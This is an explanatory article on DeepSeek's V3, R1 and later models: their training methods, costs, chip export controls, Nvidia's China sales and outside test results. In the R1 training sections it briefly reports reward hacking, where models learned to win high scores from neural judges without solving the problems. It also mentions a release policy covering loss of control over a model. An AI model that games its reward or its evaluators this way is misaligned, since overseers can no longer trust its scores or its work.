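# DeepSeek: its models, the January 2025 R1 shock, and the responses in China and abroad

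## What is DeepSeek, and how were V3 and R1 made?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that makes large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Both came close to the leading American systems at a low reported training cost. DeepSeek published both as open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model), run them and modify them. A week after R1's release, shares fell sharply in technology companies and in firms that investors had expected to profit from AI's use of electricity. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in Constellation Energy, an American power company, fell 20% in one day.

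DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, which trades with computer models that look for patterns in market data and bought clusters of AI chips for that work. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would build large language models, and in July it founded DeepSeek. Between those dates, Liang explained the plan in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with the Chinese business outlet 暗涌Waves. He said the fund was setting up a separate company because the models had no direct connection with finance.

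Much of what outsiders know about Liang's motives comes from that conversation and a second one with the same outlet in July 2024. These were his only known interviews about the company up to January 2025, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile carried by Fidelity. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of the second interview, presents artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) as the aim of the research strategy. ChinaTalk also credits two design changes, both introduced before V3 and used in it, with cutting the cost of running models so much that they started a price war among Chinese developers.

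### How V3 saves computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about one eighteenth, on each token, while a conventional model of that size would use them all. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the design that makes this possible, called a mixture of experts.

The network is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part relates a token to the tokens before it, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. V3 splits the feed-forward part into many small networks called "experts". *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging DeepSeek's models, puts their number at 256. A router compares the token's current vector with a learned vector for each expert and turns each comparison into a score between 0 and 1. Only the eight experts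 with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each weighted by its share of the eight scores. A shared component also processes every token. The experts specialise during training, without anyone assigning them subjects.

If a few experts attract most of the tokens, the chips that hold the others have little to do. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but this harms the model if the penalty is too strong. DeepSeek's engineers relied mainly on a simpler method, giving each expert an adjustable bias that counts only when the router picks eight experts for a token. After every training step, they lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones by a fixed amount. The weights used to combine the experts' outputs still come from the original scores, without the bias.

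Much of the clever engineering in V3 is adaptation to the chip it was trained on. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which were made for China with reduced chip-to-chip speed to meet American export rules. V3's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them. Chips inside one eight-chip server exchanged data at 160 gigabytes a second, but the links between servers carried only 50. The engineers therefore allowed each token to visit at most four servers. They also scheduled data transfers to run while the chips computed, because the two tasks took about equal time.

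V3 also uses less memory when generating text. To write the next token, a model uses two vectors, a "key" and a "value", for every earlier token in each attention head. Models normally keep these in a key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text. With $n$ heads of dimension $d$, each layer stores $2nd$ numbers per token. V3 instead stores one short vector per token, from which learned matrices can rebuild the keys and values for all heads, plus a small extra key that carries the token's position. The short vector has far fewer than $nd$ numbers, so the cache is much smaller, and DeepSeek's engineers report performance comparable to ordinary attention.

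The last large saving came from using less precise arithmetic. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's big matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed. Eight bits can distinguish only 256 values, so if one number in a table is unusually large, the scale must widen to fit it and the small numbers lose precision. To limit this loss, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, using groups of 128 for the intermediate results and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits while it sums 8-bit products, and in a test with sums of 4,096 terms the error reached nearly 2%. To reduce this error, the software moves the running total into a 32-bit register after every 128 terms. DeepSeek kept sensitive components, including the router and the attention calculation, at higher precision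 throughout.

To check that the shortcut did no harm, the engineers trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. The prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version, which is good evidence at those sizes. The only evidence for V3 itself is indirect. Its full training run never had an unrecoverable jump in error.

V3's main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took less than two months. DeepSeek then extended the length of text V3 can handle to 128,000 tokens and trained it to behave as an assistant. The whole process used 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour).

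### R1-Zero: learning from answers that a program can check

R1 starts from V3's base version, the network before it was trained as an assistant. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. DeepSeek's researchers skipped this at first because, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), solutions written by people often leave out the checking and second thoughts, and imitation might confine the model to human methods. They went straight to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. They called the result R1-Zero.

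Fixed rules set the reward. For a mathematics problem, the model must write its final answer in a set place, where a program checks it against the known answer. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, is for putting the working and the final answer in separately marked sections. Neither reward depends on the content of the working. The researchers chose not to use a neural network to judge these problems because, in long training runs, models find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking.

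The training rule is called group relative policy optimization. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the rule scores each one against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $A_i$ is its "advantage". Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the first answer more probable and those of the other three less probable. If three of the four answers are right, each correct one gets only +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A rare success on a hard question therefore changes the model more than a routine success on an easy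 one. R1-Zero used groups of 16 answers, in which a single correct answer gets +3.87. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question, because no answer is better than the others.

Comparing answers within the group also saves computation. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, usually of similar size to the first, to predict the expected reward. The group's average replaces that prediction. To keep training stable, the researchers limited how far one update could shift the probability of an answer and penalized the model for drifting away from a reference copy, which they replaced every 400 steps.

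Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions. The researchers tracked progress with the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a number. R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers sampled 16 attempts and took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The model's written reasoning also grew longer, although no one had asked for length. It came to include checks and fresh starts, and at some point the word "wait" suddenly became common. Part of the late improvement came from a change at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and length jumped.

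Reinforcement learning probably created less of this ability than the rise from 15.6% suggests. V3's base version had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and DeepSeek's own researchers conclude that the pre-trained model already had the potential. In their account, the base model could produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning made the good ones more frequent. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers. The researchers say this is still an open problem for tasks such as writing, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

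### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a strong problem-solver and a poor assistant. Its working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it did less well at writing and general questions. DeepSeek's researchers returned to the V3 base and trained R1 in four stages, with an intermediate version after each of the first three:

1. They collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and fine-tuned the base model on them (Dev1).
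2. They ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for working that stays in one language. This cost a little performance (Dev2).
3. They had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on these together with examples of writing and other general tasks (Dev3).
4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning. Rules still scored the reasoning problems, while two neural judges scored general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The judges came in only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

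DeepSeek's own scores show what each stage did:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, % correct) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, % correct) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
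| ArenaHard (preferred answers, %) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training on readable examples in the first stage lowered the AIME score by nearly 19 points, and the later stages recovered the loss. R1 finished only 1.9 points above R1-Zero on AIME and below it on the science questions. Programming improved a good deal, but the extra stages mostly made the model better at following instructions and writing answers people like.

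The researchers then used R1 for distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. They found that several smaller models trained this way beat the ordinary assistant versions of the same models. The smaller models matter because few people can run R1 itself. Its 671 billion parameters fill about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a personal computer has. DeepSeek also used distillation to improve V3. Although V3 was released before R1, its assistant training drew on outputs from an early model of the R1 series.

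### The models since R1

R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. Much of DeepSeek's later work has gone into agents, which are models that use software to carry out long tasks. After several updates during 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December, which combined reasoning with tool use. It released a preview of V4 in two sizes on 24 April 2026 (DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4 Preview*, 2026). V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, and V4 Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. Both handle a million tokens of text at once. The finished V4 Pro came out on 13 August, and an experimental V4 Flash that accepts images followed eight days later (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8*, 2026).

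V4.1 Flash replaced them all on 10 September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) explains that the model has 552 billion parameters, with 8 billion active when it reads input and 16 billion when it writes output. That suits agents, which reread far more text than they write. The key-value cache has also kept shrinking, and DeepSeek's Chinese announcement (2026) puts it at 1/437 of its size in the company's first model. DeepSeek considered V4.1 Flash better than V4 Pro in every respect that mattered and within days was sending V4 Pro's traffic to it. An updated version followed on 17 October, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017* (DeepSeek, 2026) presents as better at building whole software projects. A V4.1 Pro is planned, but DeepSeek's list of releases up to 13 November does not include one. On 1 December the company published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips,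 according to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (连, 2026), a report in the China Securities Journal.

### Why give the weights away?

DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the licence notice with it. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, noted that this includes commercial use of V4.1 Flash. *Assembly of Experts*, a paper from outside DeepSeek, combined the parameters of DeepSeek releases into new "Chimera" models.

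DeepSeek calls its models open source, but it releases less than that term implies. It publishes weights, detailed technical papers and some code, but not the training data, so outsiders cannot rebuild V3 or check what went into it. The R1 paper describes V3's data only in outline, as web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. It adds that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose.

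The December release for Huawei chips has gaps as well. Zhong Xinlong, an analyst at the Chinese research institute CCID, told 崔 (2026) in *热点回应丨DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* that several components of the full service were not yet all public, including the cache shared between machines. In DeepSeek's live service, 97.2% of input tokens come from that cache and need no fresh computation, so a rival hosting the model without it will find it hard to match DeepSeek's costs.

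Liang's 2024 explanation for open-sourcing had little to do with hosting. In remarks quoted in the University of Technology Sydney's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, he argued that secrecy gives only a short lead when a technology moves this fast. The lasting asset is a team that has learned how to do the work, and the team loses nothing by publishing. He also said that engineers enjoy having others follow them, and called open-sourcing "more of a cultural behaviour than a business one." This is a founder's account, and a company backed by a hedge fund could take this attitude more easily than most. But it fits DeepSeek's hiring. Fortune described Liang recruiting from China's top universities at salaries comparable to those at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and researchers who want to publish have a reason to prefer an employer that lets them.

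On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek released a risk policy that keeps its commitment to open weights but adds conditions. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that DeepSeek added them because a developer loses much of its control once weights are out, and the online service's safety filters are not released with them. DeepSeek will therefore test every candidate for release without those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) added that approval for the online service no longer carries over to the weights.

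The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model, and DeepSeek assigns each model a tier separately in each area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) summarises the tiers. If a model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model available, DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety checks. If it equals or beats that model, it needs further analysis and safeguards, and an internal ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release. If it matches the best models anywhere, open or closed, DeepSeek must document a sufficient margin of safety before releasing the weights.

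These thresholds are relative to other companies' open models. Whenever another company publishes a more capable one, DeepSeek can release more capable models without the committee's approval, even if the world has become no better at handling them. The committee consists of DeepSeek's own staff and includes outside experts only when it chooses to invite them.

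## What did the models cost, and did they show that chip export controls had failed?

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of V3 at $5.576 million by multiplying the measured GPU-hours of training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours on the company's H800s, so the main run of 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million. Extending the length of text V3 can handle took another 119,000 and training it as an assistant took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so the figure estimates what renting the chips would have cost rather than what the company spent.

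The first version of the R1 paper gave no cost. The version that *Nature* published in September 2025 gave a cost of $294,000 for training R1 from V3's base model. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of V3's total. The fair figure for R1's training also includes the cost of training V3, which brings it to about $5.87 million.

### Are the figures credible, and what do they leave out?

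When R1 came out, many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated V3's cost. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by a research group that tracks AI trends, tested this with a standard rule of thumb: training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

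DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could each do about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At full speed for 55 days, they could have done 1.46 × 10²⁵ operations, so the reported run used about 23% of the cluster's capacity. That percentage is unimpressive, whereas it would look suspiciously high if DeepSeek had hidden some of its GPU-hours. Epoch AI thought the better question was why the run had cost so much, and its answer was the traffic between experts on different chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied a general formula for training costs and got about 2.5 million GPU-hours, also close to the reported number. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price for chip time. The reported GPU-hours are therefore well supported, but the dollar cost depends on the assumed price.

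Before DeepSeek published its own figure, Epoch AI also estimated that R1's extra training cost about $1 million. It had to guess how many answers the model generated during training, so it used the settings from an earlier DeepSeek paper, which imply 524 million. The settings in *DeepSeek-R1* imply only about 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Epoch AI's estimate was therefore roughly a hundred times too high for the number of answers but only about three times too high for the cost. Either the answers were much longer than the 4,000 tokens Epoch AI assumed, or the chips did far less useful work per hour than in V3's main run, and probably both.

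The V3 report says its total excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", test runs in which engineers change or remove one component to see what it contributes. The total also leaves out salaries and any failed attempts during that research. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the larger sum for SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. They believe that DeepSeek and High-Flyer share about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a weaker chip made for China. They put spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, or $32,000 a chip, and the cost of operating them at $944 million. These numbers come from SemiAnalysis's own model of where Nvidia's chips go.

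Liang later gave a much lower count. *deepseek为什么要在此时拥抱华为？* (影子备忘录, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports that he told investors at a private meeting in July 2026 that DeepSeek was running about 20,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H series. This may not contradict SemiAnalysis, because Patel and colleagues counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which have the same computing power, and the remaining chips in their count appear to be mostly H20s.

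DeepSeek probably spends much less on staff than on hardware. Patel and colleagues counted about 150 employees and repeated a claim that the company offers promising candidates more than $1.3 million. Even if all 150 earned $1.3 million, which is very unlikely, pay would total $195 million a year.

The $5.576 million and $1.6 billion figures can both be right, because they measure different things. The first is the cost of repeating V3's training once the method is known. The second is an estimate of what two companies spent over several years on machines that they also use for trading, research and serving customers. DeepSeek's efficiency is best judged by comparing V3's training with the final training runs of similar models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, a line that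 readers of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* picked out. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, which is eleven times V3's total. V3 was therefore something like five to ten times cheaper to train than its American peers, a big saving but far smaller than a comparison with their total budgets would suggest.

### The fall of 27 January 2025

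Investors had ignored the V3 figure for a month. Then DeepSeek's app, which gave anyone free access to R1, rose to the top of Apple's US App Store, and NBC DFW described the rise as the event that shook the markets. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia lost 17% of its value, according to *Anthropic CEO* (2025), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The one-day loss of about $600 billion was a record. According to TechSpot, investors reasoned that if a Chinese start-up could make a model this strong without spending billions on Nvidia's best chips, other companies could too, and Nvidia would sell less.

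The usual reply was the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If AI becomes cheaper, people find more uses for it, and total demand for chips can rise. Patel and colleagues thought the paradox was overhyped but closer to the truth than the panic, because the price of renting H100s was already rising. They also relayed a related argument from Amodei that developers spend any savings on training bigger models because more capable models are so valuable.

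Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended the day before its shares fell. It reached $89 billion in the quarter reported in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). The investors who sold on 27 January were wrong about demand, at least over the next year and a half. It is hard to say how much of the growth came from cheaper AI, because models also became far more capable, which would have raised demand anyway.

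### The dispute over export controls

In October 2022 the United States barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and chip-to-chip speed, so Nvidia could comply by slowing only the links between chips. It made the H800, which kept all of the H100's computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, the H800's links inside a server ran at around 100 gigabytes a second when chips worked together on an operation, against 225 for the H100. The US government barred the H800 too in October 2023, after Chinese companies had had several months to buy it. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100 chips in 2021, before there were any controls.

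Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the market fell, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers who were short of chips were learning to do more with each one while American companies lost sales. V3's design gives this some support, since part of its engineering worked around the H800's slow links. But the mixture of experts, the compressed cache and the 8-bit arithmetic save money on any chip, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to develop them even without export controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* claims more cautiously that controls cannot completely prevent a country from building models near the frontier, since better methods also make models stronger.

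Amodei took the other side in an essay on 29 January 2025. He was not a neutral judge, since he had been calling for tighter controls before R1 came out and his company competes with DeepSeek. Nvidia, which argued for looser controls, was not neutral either. Amodei argued that the whole field finds efficiency improvements all the time, a passage Willison (2025) highlighted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, at a much lower cost.

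Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls fourfold each year, and Amodei thinks it may fall tenfold. By a rough calculation, costs would fall over 7 to 10 months by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 at the slower rate and 3.8 to 6.8 at the faster one. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to train, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper. That is on trend at Amodei's rate and perhaps twice as good as the trend at the slower rate. DeepSeek's engineers did excellent work, but some developer was likely to reach this cost at about this time.

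The best evidence that the controls have an effect comes from Liang. "Money has never been the problem for us ..." he said in 2024, before V3 existed. According to 影子备忘录, he told investors at the July 2026 meeting that the whole gap between Chinese and American AI came from computing power. He said DeepSeek could not buy enough chips to train a model of the largest size, which he thought would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. He joked that his purchasing team would have done brilliantly if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan that year. Liang had a motive to blame suppliers for any lag when speaking to investors, but he had made the same complaint two years earlier, when DeepSeek had no outside investors.

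R1 was poor evidence that export controls had failed, because DeepSeek had trained its base model on only 2,048 chips, which the rules had allowed it to buy. R1 did show that controls cannot keep a fixed level of capability out of reach for long. If training costs fall fourfold a year, a model that needs 32,000 chips today will need about 2,000 in two years. Controls do more to slow a country at the frontier, where developers use the savings to train bigger models. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) concluded that America needed smarter controls. The US government has since loosened them and then tightened them again.

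### Nvidia's sales to China since R1

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it offered to permit AI chip sales to China in return for 15% of the proceeds, an offer Fortune called unprecedented. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip. Under the rule that followed on 13 January 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, would judge applications case by case. Sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce the supply for American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. Nvidia shipped the chips through the United States so that the government could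 collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). This was partly because Beijing issued its own import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first approvals, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company apparently had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. This complicates the argument about Liang's shortage, because American controls are not its only cause.

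Sales rose to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's next quarter and then stopped. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle.

A day earlier, BIS had also restricted the rental of advanced chips in data centres abroad, which had remained open to Chinese companies that could not buy them. The new rule treats this remote access as an export. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that companies now also need a licence to ship such chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, where data-centre operators had been renting out capacity to Chinese customers. Operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access,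 according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a digest of SemiAnalysis's research. Chinese developers may respond by training their models at home and running them abroad.

### Did DeepSeek get restricted chips?

The estimate of 10,000 H100s raises the question of whether DeepSeek got them legally, because Nvidia could never legally sell that chip to China without a licence. In 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips illegally. The official also accused the company of supporting China's military and intelligence services. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. When Reuters reported on the allegations again in June 2026, it could not reach DeepSeek for comment, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese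 firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026).

No one has published documents that would settle the matter. Restricted chips certainly reach China in large numbers. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese users have received more than 1.5 gigawatts of them, but that figure covers the whole country and is not broken down by who has them. The accusation also has little bearing on V3's cost, because legally bought H800s were enough to train it.

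The US government could put DeepSeek on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a stronger measure than the chip rules. American companies need a licence to ship any goods, software or technology to a listed organisation, and officials usually refuse it. In 2025 a committee of several departments approved adding DeepSeek to the list. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had still not published that decision, or those on more than 100 other companies, because the administration wanted to avoid a new confrontation with Beijing, two people told Reuters.

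DeepSeek's case was part of a general halt in additions to the Entity List. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found that BIS had added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024 but had added none between October 2025 and late June 2026. The halt followed an October 2025 summit at which Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, eased their trade war. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry had accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security to hold back Chinese companies. BIS had not announced a listing of DeepSeek as of 16 November 2026.

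### Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's own

DeepSeek gets around the shortage by using Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. It adapted V4 to run on them, but that doesn't establish which chips it used to train V4. Training is much harder than running a finished model, because thousands of chips have to exchange data for weeks and a fault in one can hold up the rest. Training on Ascend chips is possible, though. 影子备忘录 reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, trained its 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 entirely on them.

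On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published software meant for both jobs. It includes a version of TileLang, a programming language for the small routines that do a model's arithmetic, and libraries for computation and for communication between chips. Each component matches one that DeepSeek had already released for Nvidia's chips. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and would have to rewrite their code to leave it. But DeepSeek had already written most of the routines for training V4 in TileLang, so much of that code can move to Ascend with few changes. In tests, the communication library sent tokens to the experts at 375 gigabytes a second and collected the results at 347, close to the hardware's limit. A full training run of a large DeepSeek model on Ascend would be much stronger evidence than these tests of one component, but DeepSeek has not announced such a run.

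Supply is the other difficulty. Liang told investors that it takes four Ascend 950s to match one comparable Nvidia chip, and that a top model would need about 200,000 Ascend 950s. DeepSeek has ordered 160,000 for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report that 影子备忘录 cites. That is about 40,000 fewer than Liang's estimate, and Huawei may take a year to deliver them.

DeepSeek is also designing its own chip. *Deepseek决定自造“芯脏”* (听筒Tech, 2026) recounts a July 2026 Reuters report in which three people said the project had begun about a year earlier and was still at an early stage. The chip is for running models rather than training them, which would cut the cost of serving DeepSeek's users and free other chips for training. Designing an advanced AI chip costs around $500 million by one industry estimate, which DeepSeek can afford after raising about 51 billion yuan ($7.4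 billion) in June. Manufacturing may be harder, because the November rule makes it more difficult for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. If DeepSeek has to use factories in China, it will probably compete with Huawei for their limited capacity.

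## How capable, safe and censored are the models in outside tests?

The most detailed outside tests of DeepSeek's models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which is part of the standards agency NIST and is now called CAISSI. In September 2025 it published a study of R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1, a successor to V3. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4 were closed models, while OpenAI's gpt-oss had open weights, like DeepSeek's models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so its results describe the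 models and not DeepSeek's app.

### Capability and cost

The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in cybersecurity. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 40%, according to figures CAISI published that December in a study of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, Opus 4 solved 66.7% and V3.1 solved 54.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the gap was only about one point. DeepSeek was also improving quickly. R1 had solved only 25.4% of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss on all six benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

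CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the best American ones. CAISI (2026) gives these scores:

| Test (% solved) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
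| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The combined score comes from item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

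$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model's odds of success (its chance of solving the task divided by its chance of failing) are therefore $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the difficulty cancels out. CAISI scales the scores so that every 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are $3^{2.3}$, or about 12.5, times as good. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), V4 Pro's odds are 1 to 12.5, so it would succeed about 7% of the time. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 42% of the time.

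A single score for each model hides considerable differences between domains. V4 Pro is close to the best American models in mathematics and science but far behind in hacking and abstract puzzles. CAISI gives its five domains equal weight, so the one puzzle benchmark counts as much as all the mathematics tests together. A different weighting could make the lag noticeably smaller.

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only about two months old. These results may differ from CAISI's because DeepSeek reported public benchmarks, whose questions may have been in training data, while CAISI included tests it had kept private. But GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same profile as V4 Pro, with high scores on the well-known tests and low ones on PortBench and the hacking exercises. This suggests that much of the difference arises because the older public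 tests have become too easy to separate strong models.

CAISI's findings on cost changed between the two studies. In 2025 it found that one model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. In 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The 2026 comparison used the total cost of tasks that both models solved, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens.

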